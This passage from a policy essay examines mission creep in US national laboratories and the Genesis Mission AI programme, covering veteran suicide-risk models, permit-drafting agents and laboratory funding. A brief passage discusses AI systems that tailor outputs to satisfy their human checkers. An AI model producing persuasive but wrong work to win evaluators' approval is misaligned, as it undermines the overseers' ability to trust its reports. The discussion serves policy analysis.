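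A team that included researchers from the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Sandia built one of the resulting models. *High dimensional predictions of suicide risk in 4.2 million US Veterans* (Dhaubhadel, Ganguly and colleagues, 2024) represents each veteran by 210 variables. The team recorded the 190 variables that could change over time in eight intervals covering seven and a half years. Because suicide is rare, they first trained several models on a broader outcome that also included suicide attempts and overdoses. This raised the number of cases in their largest dataset from 31,371 to 260,579. They then combined the models and adjusted the combination to predict suicide alone.

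The combined model had a c-statistic of 0.73 for suicide within two years and 0.83 for the broader outcome. The c-statistic is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who has the outcome than to one who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5. The test group of about 4.2 million veterans had 2,812 suicides in two years, or one for every 1,500 people. If a model identified a group with thirty times the average risk, about 98 in every 100 members would still not die by suicide in that time. The model can help staff decide whom to contact first, but they cannot use it to determine what any one veteran will do.

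The VA already had a programme for acting on such scores. REACH VET began in 2017 with the VA's own algorithm, and it offers extra care to patients whose predicted risk is in the top 0.1 per cent at their medical centre. An early study, *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, found a 5 per cent reduction in the probability of a recorded suicide attempt, and more patients with new safety plans.

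The evidence on deaths is less encouraging. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans*, compared patients in the programme with those just below the threshold, and both groups with similar patients from before it began. They found no association between the programme and suicide deaths over 6, 12 or 24 months. At 24 months the estimated risk was 0.92 times what it would otherwise have been, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.68 to 1.24. The programme could therefore have prevented almost a third of these deaths or none. Dent and colleagues calculated that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10 per cent difference over a year. Another limit is that most of the people who died by suicide were outside the high-risk group, according to *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET*.

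All of these studies tested the VA's earlier algorithm, so they do not show whether the laboratories' work saves lives. Justice and colleagues wrote that the laboratory partnership was helping to improve the REACH VET model and would add the nine life events. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes an updated version with 650 predictors, built from data on more than 7 million veterans. It is unclear how much of this version came from the laboratories. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that the VA removed race and ethnicity as risk factors and, after complaints that it was overlooking women, added military sexual trauma and partner violence.

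The laboratories have also helped without building new models of people. Oak Ridge National Laboratory made an expanded version of a VA algorithm run 300 times faster. The algorithm finds veterans who fill their prescriptions irregularly, a sign of higher suicide risk. The partnership has continued to grow, and *Increasing value in the Veterans Affairs Healthcare System (VA) with precision health* (Justice, McMahon and colleagues, 2026) reports on eight further projects, including one on suicide risk screening.

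A use of AI can need a model of people and still be worth having. If a better model let a nurse reach one more veteran in time, most people would think the laboratories had used their computers well. A sponsor that enforces a strict domain restriction has to give up such uses or pay someone else to develop them. This probably makes the restriction harder to defend than a ban on something unpopular, since the first request for an exception may come from a hospital.

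The method could also be used outside medicine. An agency could train a fraud detector in much the same way by replacing suicide attempts with confirmed cases of benefit fraud, and health records with bank records. Even the medical uses produce sensitive lists. Of the 227 AI uses in the VA's 2024 inventory, Government Executive (2025) found four aimed largely at identifying veterans at risk of suicide. It also describes a tool that identifies veterans who have both access to a gun and an active opioid addiction, which could help doctors save lives but might also interest the police.

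### Permits and procured language models

Environmental permitting looks like a much safer use. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, and the resulting documents are mostly about rivers, roads and wildlife. According to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2024), an environmental impact statement usually costs $100,000 to $1 million and takes two to four years. The laboratory has tried to reduce both the cost and the time with PermitAI, a project that the Energy Department's Office of Policy funds.

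According to ExecutiveGov, PermitAI began as a pilot to bring past NEPA decisions together in one place. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory turned the documents into a machine-readable dataset, then built a search tool that lets federal reviewers ask questions in plain language. By June 2026, the laboratory counted more than 140,000 documents from over fifty years and planned search tools for companies and the public (Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, 2026). The Tri-Cities Area Journal of Business wrote that the team "has steadily expanded its focus". In Siegel's terms, this is task accretion, because each new tool still serves the original aim of faster permitting.

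The team has also begun to test whether AI can write the documents. TechInformed reports that the laboratory and OpenAI produced DraftNEPABench, a set of drafting tasks, with help from 19 experts on environmental review. A drafting agent has to read technical reports that can run to hundreds of pages, check them against each other and write a section that meets the legal requirements. According to slides from the Department of Energy, agents could save one to five hours per subsection, or up to roughly 15 per cent of drafting time. This estimate does not show that permits are issued faster, and OpenAI sells the kind of model that the benchmark tests. Drafting is only part of a process that can take four years, so the whole process would speed up by a smaller percentage.

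This work doesn't require predictions about particular people. But a large language model already contains models of people when a laboratory starts using it. A programme whose rules prohibit models of people therefore breaks them as soon as it adopts a large language model, even if its staff only want summaries of geology reports. The only exception would be a model whose developers had somehow filtered people out of its training data.

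There is a serious objection to the first premise's focus on surveillance and casework, which is that an ordinary purchase can end the restriction before any security agency is interested. An intelligence analyst who wants summaries of intercepted messages may well use the same product as a biologist who wants summaries of journal articles.

A sponsor could argue that the restriction applies only to the scientific system, so a language model in the permits office is irrelevant to it. This is true only if the two systems are kept separate. If scientists use the language model to choose the scientific system's training data, write its code or explain its results, a system that models people would influence one that was supposed to have no such models. The rule would need a definition of which uses of a general assistant count as part of the science.

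Kumar and Garrabrant worried mainly about a system that can tailor its outputs to the people who check them, and this risk is not always greatest in the most sensitive uses. A suicide-risk model holds intimate information about veterans, but its developers score it against recorded attempts and deaths, and it has no information about what would please the developers. An agent that drafts permits handles much less private material, but by this measure it is riskier than the suicide-risk model or surveillance cameras, because its work has to satisfy a human reader and its underlying model has learned a great deal about what readers find convincing.

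## How American national laboratories took on new missions

The second premise of the argument against public sponsorship is that public science programmes tend to take on security and administrative work that involves people. The US national laboratories have the longest record for testing this premise. Several date from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Contractors run 16 of the 17 for the government, which classes those 16 as federally funded research and development centres. A Congressional Research Service briefing, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026), lists "mission creep" at such centres among the issues that interest Congress, along with federal oversight and competition with private firms.

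### From atomic energy to energy of every kind

After the war, Congress put the laboratories under the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Civilians dominated the commission, as Allen recounts in a Physics Today roundtable, and universities or industrial firms managed the laboratories for it. But the commission's work was still partly military, because it designed and built the country's nuclear weapons.

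The historian Peter Westwick's book *The National Labs* studies six of the laboratories from 1947 to 1974. According to Hoddeson's (2004) review of the same name, he treats them as parts of one system, like planets around the AEC. He came to define a national laboratory as a multipurpose institution with facilities for outside researchers. Under that definition, it is normal for a laboratory to take up a new subject, and it is hard to say what would count as leaving its mission.

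Westwick calls the years from 1963 to 1974 a period of adaptation. Oak Ridge, which began as a wartime pilot plant for making plutonium, lost a large project in 1961 when the government cancelled its nuclear-powered aircraft. Over the next decade its researchers took up desalination and environmental studies, partly funded by other agencies. The AEC's founding law had confined it to atomic energy, but in 1971 Congress amended the law to let its laboratories study any kind of energy.

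In October 1973, Arab oil producers stopped selling to the United States, and the world price roughly quadrupled within months. Congress abolished the AEC the following year and gave its laboratories to a new energy research agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Sandia, a weapons laboratory, built a centre in California where outside scientists could study engines and flames. Congress also set up a solar energy institute in Colorado that did no weapons work.

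Legislators made these changes openly, so they were redirection rather than mission creep. The changes moved the laboratories away from weapons and did not require models of people. Even so, the AEC's restriction to one subject lasted only 25 years, which matters for a science-only AI programme whose founding law would contain a similar restriction.

### Competition between laboratories

Rivalry also gave the laboratories reasons to expand. The government opened Lawrence Livermore in 1952 as a second weapons design laboratory to compete with Los Alamos. The laboratory directors formed a club and tried in 1957 to act together, but Hoddeson recounts that each defended his own laboratory and diverted the group from its common problems. A director competing with other laboratories has a reason to enter any promising field before a rival does, even if it falls outside the laboratory's original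 purpose.

The department's Office of Science, which oversees ten of the laboratories, still worries about this. Its *Strategic Partnership Projects Policy in the Office of Science* warns that a laboratory might try to attract more customers by spending overhead money on abilities that another laboratory already has. It also warns of a "job-shop mentality", in which a laboratory takes on so many small contracts that it neglects its own work.

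### When the Cold War ended

The clearest case of a threatened mission came in the early 1990s. At the peak of the Cold War, American security agencies spent more than $60 billion a year on defence research, nearly two-thirds of all government research spending, according to The American Prospect (1992). The magazine called the three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia) the crown jewels of this system and saw a gradual loss of funding as one possible future for them. The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992.

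The laboratories looked for other work. Proposals for new missions included industrial competitiveness and industrial ecology, according to *Fixing the National Laboratory System* in Issues in Science and Technology. GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded in *Department of Energy* (1995) that the laboratories lacked clearly defined missions. The department had tried to create an office to coordinate the laboratories, but GAO found that the existing office had no authority to settle disputes between the branches that funded their work.

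In February 1995, a task force under Robert Galvin, a former head of the electronics company Motorola, published the best-known review of the laboratories, the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Alternative Futures for the Department of Energy National Laboratories*. After ten months of work, the 23 members found it ironic that the laboratories were "searching so hard for new missions" when plenty of important work remained in their traditional fields. They thought that the system was too big for its work, with spare capacity in weapons design, and that politics had made it hard to close anything. They said the laboratories could not realistically keep their size by claiming new missions.

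Livermore had the most spare capacity, as it by then supported only four of the eleven weapon designs in the American stockpile. Galvin's task force proposed moving much of Livermore's weapons work to other laboratories over five years. Livermore would keep enough expertise to work against the spread of nuclear weapons, verify arms treaties and support the intelligence agencies. The task force considered these activities already "a major mission" of the weapons laboratories. This was a security programme adding more security work, and some of it, such as judging another government's intentions, involves people more than bomb physics does.

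The task force was inconsistent about how firmly to limit the laboratories. It rejected the idea that they could serve "an extraordinarily broad role" in the nation's research, and Physics Today reported that it opposed the Clinton administration's plan to push them into industrial partnerships. But it also recommended that the weapons laboratories continue non-nuclear research for as long as a customer would pay for it, if the research grew out of weapons work and covered its share of costs. It summarized the laboratories' purpose with the sentence "Virtually everything the laboratories do is energy," a mission so broad that it gives an overseer almost no grounds for refusing a project.

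The department did not adopt a much tighter focus. GAO's *Department of Energy* (1997) described continuing frustration over the laboratories' loss of focus and found that the department still managed them "program by program". An official responsible for one programme can approve a sensible addition to it without anyone considering how the laboratory as a whole has changed. Livermore survived and kept designing weapons. It spent $2.2 billion on research and development in fiscal year 2025, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D expenditures at federally funded research and development centers*.

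### After September 2001

Congress responded to the attacks of September 2001 by establishing the Department of Homeland Security the next year. The new department became a large customer of the national laboratories, and Congress gave it unusual access to them. The DOE Office of Science explains that, under current law, Homeland Security's missions at the laboratories have "equal status" with the Energy Department's own, so the Energy Department does not count them as outside work. The smallpox simulations at Los Alamos used Homeland Security money.

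Congress did this openly too, so it was redirection. But the decision also removed a check on everything that followed. Homeland Security projects do not have to go through the approval process that applies to, say, Army projects, so later changes can attract less attention than the original decision did.

### How another agency buys work

Other outside sponsors use a programme that the Department of Energy called Work for Others until March 2015 and now calls Strategic Partnership Projects. The department stated at the time that none of the changes were substantive. The programme's main legal authority comes from the Economy Act of 1932, which lets one federal agency buy services from another, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which lets the laboratories work for outsiders when private facilities are inadequate.

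Projects can start in several ways, as GAO's *National Laboratories* (2013) explains. A sponsor may find a laboratory through its website or through its scientists' contacts, or the laboratory may answer another agency's call for research proposals. The two sides negotiate the work, and the sponsor normally pays its full cost. Under the Department of Energy's *Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026), the order that has governed work for federal sponsors since August 2026, a project has to meet four conditions:

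- It is consistent with, or complements, the missions of the department and the laboratory.
- It does not harm programmes already assigned to the laboratory.
- It does not put the laboratory in direct competition with private American firms.
- It does not create a detrimental future burden on the department's resources.

A federal official has to certify in writing that the project meets the requirements, and may not delegate this to the contractor. Intelligence projects also need approval from the department's intelligence office.

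Suppose the Army wants a weapons laboratory to write software that predicts which villagers will help insurgents. National security is already one of the laboratory's missions. If the laboratory has spare programmers, no firm sells the same thing and the Army pays the full cost, the project could meet all four conditions. It would also have to follow the department's separate rules to protect people whose identifiable data researchers use. But nobody has to ask whether the laboratory should be building models of people.

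Under a quicker procedure, an official can approve a master scope of work, a general description of what a laboratory will do for federal sponsors. The contractor then decides whether each new project fits the description and informs the official in writing, without needing separate approval. A scope that covers "analysis of sensor data" might begin with radiation detectors and later include street cameras. Officials can review these decisions, but each is the kind of small step Koops meant when he called function creep imperceptible.

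The Department of Energy (2018) had already included the master scope in an earlier order. The 2026 order also lets federal field managers delegate review and approval to laboratory directors, who work for the contractor. At the civilian laboratories, this applies only to projects within a scope that the department has already approved. The provision for the weapons laboratories has no such limit, though the ban on delegating the certification still applies. The order also gives the NNSA, the part of the department that maintains nuclear weapons, a "central coordinating and advocacy office" for these projects. It is reasonable for an office to help sponsors and laboratories work together, but that role makes it poorly placed to enforce a domain restriction.

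Oversight has other weaknesses. The Office of Science pays for its federal monitoring of outside projects partly through a charge on those projects. It set the charge at 3 per cent in 2021 (DOE Office of Science, 2021), and the charge has been 1 per cent since October 2025. The office also looks more closely at any laboratory whose outside work approaches 20 per cent of its budget. That threshold could catch a laboratory becoming dependent on outside money, but it would miss a small project on a new and sensitive subject.

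### GAO's criticisms and the department's replies

GAO audited the programme in 2013. At 8 of the 17 laboratories, federal site officials reported that they had approved projects without independently verifying the laboratory's own judgement that the work met the conditions. At 12 laboratories, written procedures for budgeting projects and charging costs were limited or missing. A separate inspection had found that one laboratory charged the department's own projects for an estimated $400,000 of the costs of outside work.

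The department generally agreed with the report. In 2014 it reminded its contracting officers that they could not leave the decision to contractors, and it later required regular reviews of how the laboratories price outside work. According to GAO, the department carried out four of the six recommendations.

The two recommendations the department did not carry out matter more for mission creep. GAO wanted an annual summary of outside work at all the laboratories. The department had stopped producing one because it considered the requirement outdated, and in 2016 it removed the requirement from its order. GAO also asked the department to measure whether the programme met its objectives. The department replied that one set of measures would not suit every laboratory, and later said it had "no programmatic or fiscal standing" over the number, direction, types or objectives of projects.

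That view is defensible as accounting, since the sponsor chooses and pays for the project. But a legislator who wanted to know whether the laboratories were doing more surveillance each year would have to make a special request for the figures, and GAO warned that the answers might not be comparable between laboratories or over time. So even without secrecy, the laboratories' work could change substantially before outsiders noticed.

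### Who pays

From fiscal year 2008 to 2012, the national laboratories did about $2 billion of work a year for outside sponsors. Federal agencies paid for about 88 per cent of it in 2012, and most of that money came from the Department of Defense. Outside work fell from 17 per cent of the laboratories' total work to about 13 per cent over the period.

National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Surpassed $31 Billion* (2025) gives newer figures for the 16 contractor-run laboratories, though its survey of research spending does not count quite the same things. In the 2024 fiscal year the laboratories spent $21.3 billion of federal money on research and development, of which $3.5 billion, or 16 per cent, came from agencies other than the Energy Department. Defense provided $2.3 billion, two-thirds of this outside money, and Homeland Security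 $350 million, a tenth. Health and Human Services, which funds most federal medical research, provided only about $95 million. Research spending at all federally funded R&D centres changed little the following year, according to the same body's *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025* (2026).

The average conceals very large differences. The table gives each sponsor's share of the federal research money that eight laboratories spent in 2024.

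| Laboratory | Original purpose | Federal research spending | Defense | Homeland Security | All agencies except Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia | Weapons engineering | $4.6 billion | 25% | 2% | 30% |
| Idaho | Testing reactors | $1.6 billion | 15% | 6% | 28% |
| Pacific Northwest | Research for a plutonium works | $1.6 billion | 14% | 6% | 24% |
| Lawrence Livermore | Weapons design | $2.2 billion | 18% | 1% | 20% |
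| Oak Ridge | Plutonium pilot plant | $2.1 billion | 4% | Under 1% | 14% |
| Los Alamos | Weapons design | $3.9 billion | 2% | Under 1% | 7% |
| Brookhaven | Civilian nuclear science | $0.7 billion | Under 1% | Under 1% | 4% |
| Fermilab | Particle physics | $0.4 billion | Under 1% | 0% | Under 1% |

The last column measures how much each laboratory depends on agencies other than the Energy Department, so a low figure does not mean that its work is civilian. Los Alamos has a low outside share because its weapons money comes from the Energy Department. Idaho's total is hard to compare with its totals for earlier years because the laboratory began counting much more of its work as research in 2024.

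These figures are not enough to work out the intelligence agencies' share. Across all 42 federally funded centres, the survey attributes about $1 million to the Central Intelligence Agency and $11 million to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. But it lists another $485 million under unnamed agencies, partly for security reasons, and several large intelligence agencies belong to the Defense Department, so the true figure could be many times the published one.

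The funding figures support the claim that some laboratories do a great deal of security work for outside sponsors, but they do not show how much of it is human-facing. GAO's example of a defence project was a laser system that cleans chemical agents off Army equipment, which needs no model of people. By contrast, NNSA's *Strategic Partnership Projects (SPP)* lists artificial intelligence and "collection and linguistics services" among the work that its sites do for others, and linguistics involves human language.

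### The Human Genome Project and open machines

The same pressures have also drawn weapons laboratories into civilian science. The best example is the Human Genome Project, which determined almost the entire sequence of human DNA between 1990 and 2003. The Department of Energy was the first to propose a programme, though most people associate the project with the National Institutes of Health.

The Department of Energy's interest in the human genome grew out of research on the effects of the atomic bomb. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had paid for studies of how radiation affects heredity, including research on survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and their children. In December 1984, geneticists met in Utah to discuss whether they could detect new mutations in those children, and concluded that existing methods were not sensitive enough. Charles DeLisi, who ran the department's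 health and environmental research, then began to promote sequencing the whole genome, and the department held a planning workshop in Santa Fe in March 1986.

The weapons laboratories already had useful skills. Los Alamos had run GenBank, a public database of DNA sequences, since 1982, and both Los Alamos and Livermore had machines that could sort chromosomes. Some biologists were suspicious of the genome project, and the geneticist David Botstein mocked it as a programme for unemployed bomb-makers. He was partly right, because spare capacity and a search for new work did help bring the laboratories into the project. The laboratories also competed with each other until 1997, when the Department of Energy merged the genome centres at Livermore, Los Alamos and Berkeley into a joint institute. That institute went on to sequence three human chromosomes.

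The mechanisms that gave the laboratories new security customers also contributed to the Human Genome Project, one of the most open projects in biology, whose scientists agreed to publish new sequence data within a day. A domain restriction on human models would not have prevented the project, because DNA sequences describe people's bodies, not what they think or want. The laboratories' expansion has no fixed direction and depends heavily on who has money and an interesting problem, which for the last two decades has often been security agencies.

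Research machines have moved from civilian to military purposes as well as the reverse. In 1972 Los Alamos, a weapons laboratory, opened a powerful accelerator that physicists from many universities used to study atomic nuclei. The accelerator acquired a military purpose because its nuclear physics funding ended in the 1990s and the weapons programme became its main sponsor. Outside scientists continued to use its neutrons.

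The National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Livermore, was intended from the beginning for both weapons research and basic science. Galvin's task force supported it partly because it would preserve expertise in weapons physics and partly because its extreme temperatures would interest astrophysicists. The task force also warned that the laser might not attract the scientists the weapons programme needed, was unlikely to lead to useful fusion energy in the foreseeable future, and might complicate negotiations on a test ban. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board recommended that new facilities of this kind be as open to outside scientists as national security allowed. The laser opened in 2009, and outside researchers now compete for a small part of its time.

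### Laboratories that began with civilian science

Most of these cases are weak evidence for the second premise. A weapons laboratory that takes on counter-terrorism or intelligence work has diversified, but it was never limited to science. Brookhaven and Fermilab are a better test.

A group of universities founded Brookhaven in 1947 at a former Army camp in New York State, to give civilian scientists reactors and accelerators that no single university could afford. Its outside users complained about access rather than about the military. In 1963 the physicist Leon Lederman argued that Brookhaven was not a "truly national laboratory" because it favoured researchers from its own region. Hoddeson explains that the idea of a truly national laboratory helped bring the next big accelerator to the Midwest, at what became Fermilab.

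In 2024, Brookhaven spent $3.5 million of Defense Department money and Fermilab spent $2.2 million, about 0.5 per cent of each laboratory's federal research spending. The Thomas Jefferson laboratory in Virginia, another accelerator centre, spent none. Brookhaven has a department that works against nuclear proliferation, and some of its money from the Energy Department pays for security work. Even so, Brookhaven, which is nearly eighty years old, and Fermilab, which is nearly sixty, are still mainly scientific institutions.

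Fermilab also lost a core mission but did not turn to security work. In September 2011 it shut down the Tevatron, for many years the world's most powerful particle collider. Its physicists moved to studying neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything, and the Energy Department continued to pay. Laboratories whose mission ends therefore seem to turn to defence mainly when they already have defence sponsors or skills, or when their usual sponsor stops paying.

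A laboratory's organisation may matter less than it seems to. Westwick contrasts an academic Brookhaven with a more "functional" Los Alamos, but Hoddeson objects that Los Alamos also began with academic divisions. Its leaders reorganised it in the summer of 1944, when scientists discovered that plutonium made in reactors undergoes spontaneous fission, which would have ruined the planned bomb. Its academic structure did not prevent an urgent purpose from taking over, though Los Alamos had been building a weapon from the start.

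The equipment probably explains part of the difference. The Army has little use for a particle accelerator several kilometres around, and the physicists who run it would need retraining for most other military work. Large general-purpose computers are much easier to redirect, as the veterans' suicide project showed. In this respect, a science-only AI programme would be closer to Oak Ridge or Livermore than to Fermilab, even if its charter looked like Fermilab's.

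## The Genesis Mission and its security purposes

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a US national programme of AI for science, by executive order on 24 November 2025 and gave it to the Department of Energy. Its goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The mission is a current test of the second premise, that public science programmes tend to take on security and administrative work involving people.

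In the White House order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), Trump compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. He directs the Department of Energy to train foundation models, large models that researchers can adapt to many tasks, on the government's scientific data. The department must also build AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, to test hypotheses and automate research. The order declares both scientific and security aims, promising faster discovery, stronger national security, "energy dominance", a more productive workforce and a better return on public research money.

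The shared computing system is called the American Science and Security Platform, after its two purposes. It combines supercomputers and cloud computing with data, models, agents and robotic laboratories. A clause on cybersecurity refers to the platform's "national security and competitiveness mission" without mentioning science.

The order's list of subjects looks much more like domain restriction. The programme's first problems, which the order calls challenges, had to span six priority domains:

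- advanced manufacturing
- biotechnology
- critical materials
- nuclear fission and fusion
- quantum information science
- semiconductors and microelectronics.

None of the six domains is about people, and a researcher who wanted science-only AI might have drawn up a similar list. But the word "including" introduces the list, so the six are a minimum and officials can add others.

### Three ways to grow

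The energy secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 challenges, and the president's science adviser then had 30 days to work with other agencies on a longer list that could include challenges they proposed. Agencies that join use the platform for research on the listed challenges, in keeping with the law and their own missions. For the Department of Homeland Security, those missions include border control and counter-terrorism.

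The order also requires a plan for adding datasets from other agencies, universities and approved companies, subject to privacy and secrecy rules. Privacy law limits who may use a record and for what purpose, but an agency could still train a model to predict people's behaviour from records it may lawfully use.

The energy secretary also has to update the list of challenges every year to reflect progress, "emerging national needs" and the administration's research priorities. Congress does not vote on the changes.

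The order does not exclude any field of use. Surveillance and benefits casework are not among the six domains, but an official could propose either by describing it as a science and technology challenge of national importance. The energy secretary must report every year to the president, through his science adviser and budget director, on the platform's status, links between laboratories, users, research results, partnerships and any new powers the programme needs. The report does not have to cover changes of purpose or models of people.

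Soon after the order appeared, the legal researchers Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) read it more narrowly in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*. They pointed out that an executive order cannot create funding or legal authority, and that this one directs only the Department of Energy to take specific actions; they considered other agencies' involvement more of an aspiration. They also noted that the order leaves open who may use the platform and whether it will serve science broadly or only security priorities.

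### The first 26 challenges

The Department of Energy published 26 challenges on 12 February 2026. Its *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* describes each one on a page, with enough detail to sort them roughly by how closely a system would have to represent people. The last column counts the challenges that belong to the department's weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA).

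| What the system represents | Number | Challenges | NNSA's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No people | 18 | Fusion, minerals, particle physics, warhead materials and 14 others | 4 |
| Traces that people leave | 2 | Nuclear emergencies, nuclear proliferation | 2 |
| Populations | 1 | The electricity grid | 0 |
| Individuals | 0 | None | 0 |
| Conversation and text | 5 | Buildings, reactor licensing, quantum algorithms, old nuclear records, safety paperwork | 2 |

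Some of these placements are debatable. The grid challenge is mostly electrical engineering, but planners have to forecast demand, which depends on what households and firms do. The quantum challenge is in the bottom row because one of its tools would turn ordinary-language requests into instructions for a quantum computer. The buildings challenge is there only because it includes faster permits.

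The safety paperwork challenge is the clearest example of using AI for administrative work. NNSA wants large language models and agents to read the safety rules for its high-hazard plants, automate safety analyses and write work plans. It expects to cut planning and documentation time by more than half. The description calls the existing rules "mostly well-intended" but incompatible with the urgency of weapons production. Like an agent that drafts permits, such a system could make convincing mistakes, but here a mistake could cause a nuclear accident.

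Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* counts seven of the 26 challenges as focused on nuclear weapons and national security. It describes work on nuclear emergencies, forensics, proliferation, old test data, experiments, weapons production and safety paperwork. Counting the challenges assigned to NNSA gives eight, because the agency is also responsible for one on materials for the nuclear arsenal. That challenge includes AI agents that invent and test new ways to purify plutonium.

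Four of NNSA's eight challenges involve people or their writing, compared with four of the other 18. This somewhat supports the view that security work brings in models of people, but there are so few challenges that reclassifying one or two would change the comparison substantially. NNSA's other four challenges are about weapons but need only physics and engineering. A strict domain restriction would have allowed them and excluded the work on faster building permits.

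Bahrad Sokhansanj, who once worked at Lawrence Livermore, told Scientific American that the remaining challenges are more relevant to national security than they look. A particle accelerator, for example, can help show how particles behave inside a weapon. Almost any ambitious physics programme would have such dual uses. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, sees AI in weapons work as the next step in a long history of computing rather than a great leap.

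### Looking for secret nuclear programmes

The proliferation challenge is the most likely of the 26 to lead to surveillance. NNSA wants foundation models and agents that combine satellite images, sensor readings, government data and public information such as news reports and company records. The system would look for anomalies that might indicate a secret nuclear programme, then give an analyst the evidence and a confidence score.

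Much of this work doesn't require modelling people, since a satellite can detect heat from an undeclared reactor without anyone knowing who built it. But the February description also mentions investigating and prosecuting potential threats. Because prosecutors charge people, the system would at some point have to help analysts judge what someone did and probably what they intended. If a firm orders unusually strong metal tubes, an analyst wants to know whether the buyer's explanation is plausible.

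The evidence packages also raise the problem that Kumar and Garrabrant described. Developers can check a model of heat from reactors against known reactors, but few secret programmes have been confirmed, so they may have to judge the packages by whether analysts find them persuasive. Lin warned that many people treat AI as an oracle, especially when they are evaluating a possible attack.

The department hopes the project will "establish a model for AI-driven monitoring in other critical security domains". The Sonoma cameras also began as a way to detect the spread of nuclear weapons and were later used to track people in Iraq. Here the department has announced the wider use in advance, so people can raise objections before it happens.

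By July 2026 the department had rewritten the challenge. The new version involves more sensitive data and lists intelligence information and commercial data among the sources. It no longer mentions prosecution and focuses on weapons development by America's adversaries, which makes the stated target more clearly foreign.

### NNSA's request to industry

On 1 December 2025, within a week of the order, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) responded by requesting information from AI developers, cloud companies, universities and think tanks, with answers due by 23 January. NNSA's *NNSA Demonstrates Swift Action on Genesis Mission* (2025) lists four subjects: developing and running AI on classified systems, preparing data for training, improving models, and forms of partnership. It describes the agency's part in the mission as including "accelerating nuclear weapons development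 timelines" and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

NNSA's request for information shows what it wanted to buy, not what it has contracted for or built. But NNSA published the request more than two months before the department published the 26 challenges, so the weapons work was not added after the science had started.

NNSA also wants "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering". According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, Congress had used similar language in a 2025 law that gave the department $150 million for AI models. The subject matter of such a system would satisfy a domain restriction, because the system could work on plasma and metals without modelling people. But a system that keeps changing itself is harder to inspect, and Garrabrant hoped inspection would make such a restriction enforceable. If the work is also classified, fewer outsiders can inspect it.

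### Commercial language models at the laboratories

The Genesis Mission relies on companies whose main products are general language models. The Department of Energy lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI among its partner organisations, along with Palantir and Scale AI, which prepares training data. The think tank IFP also names Anthropic among the companies that have signed agreements with the department. According to slides from Idaho National Laboratory, members of the mission's consortium intend to contribute computing power and "AI tokens", the small units of text by which companies measure the use of their models.

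URSA, a Los Alamos system, gives a better idea of how the laboratories use agents than partnerships do, because a partnership does not show which models a laboratory runs or what it uses them for. According to the Department of Energy, URSA divides research among several agents that plan the steps, write and run code, search the web, summarise papers, and propose and refine hypotheses. Researchers have used URSA to look for new materials and to design fuel capsules for fusion experiments, and the department has adapted it for the shared platform.

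The materials and the capsules have nothing to do with people, but an agent that reads papers and searches the web has to handle human writing. Nine of the 26 challenges from February mention agents, and five of these are in the table's top row. Developers usually build such agents on general language models. If they do so here, at most 13 challenges would pass a strict ban on human models, down from 18.

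IFP argues that ready-made language models will not be enough for many challenges, which will need custom models. Custom models would help a sponsor enforce domain restriction, because a laboratory can train them on measurements alone. But researchers will probably use both kinds, so the sponsor would have to keep the two separate.

IFP also describes Genesis as "more than an AI-for-science initiative", because the department wants to use AI in operations, permitting and other bureaucratic work. IFP considers this an advantage and suggests other agencies could learn from it. The Interior Department, for example, might apply methods from the reactor challenge to offshore oil rigs and wind turbines. Administrative use of AI could then spread through the government without anyone expanding the Genesis Mission.

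### From 26 challenges to 33

IFP advised the department to choose fewer than 26 priorities and observed that the Manhattan Project had only one goal. It also expected a shorter list to meet resistance that a long one avoids, because different laboratories work on different challenges and members of Congress want money for their own states.

On 22 July 2026, the government expanded the list. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes a "whole-of-government initiative" with contributions from more than 15 agencies. A White House official told reporters that the expansion had been in development for months, according to FedScoop (2026). The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already said publicly in February that he looked forward to adding challenges from other agencies, in the Department of Energy's *Energy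 Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026).

The Department of Energy's new list, *Genesis Mission*, has 33 challenges. Of the ten that are essentially new, four are medical, two are about basic science, and four are under the heading "Protecting the Nation from Emerging Threats". One broad challenge on nuclear deterrence replaces four of NNSA's earlier ones. The agencies have now used two of the order's three routes for growth, by proposing challenges and offering data. The first yearly revision is due in 2027.

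Security challenges remained a minority of the list. NNSA had 8 of the 26 challenges in February (31 per cent), and the heading on threats covers 9 of the 33 in July (27 per cent), including one that is largely about NASA's plans for the Moon. But the headings are an unreliable guide to which challenges concern security, because the department lists a new challenge on designing conventional and nuclear weapons under threats, while the White House announcement lists it under "Building American Industrial Strength".

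Some civilian challenges also acquired military purposes. In February, the microelectronics challenge briefly mentioned national security as one use of better chips. The July version kept the title but covered chips that withstand radiation, the needs of flight vehicles, and faster design and certification of components for the nuclear deterrent. The title of a challenge on quantum systems now included the words "and Use", and the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, became a participant.

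These revisions are the closest the Genesis Mission comes to mission creep. Each is small and easy to miss without comparing the two documents. But both documents are public, the order had already named security as a purpose, and neither challenge requires a model of people.

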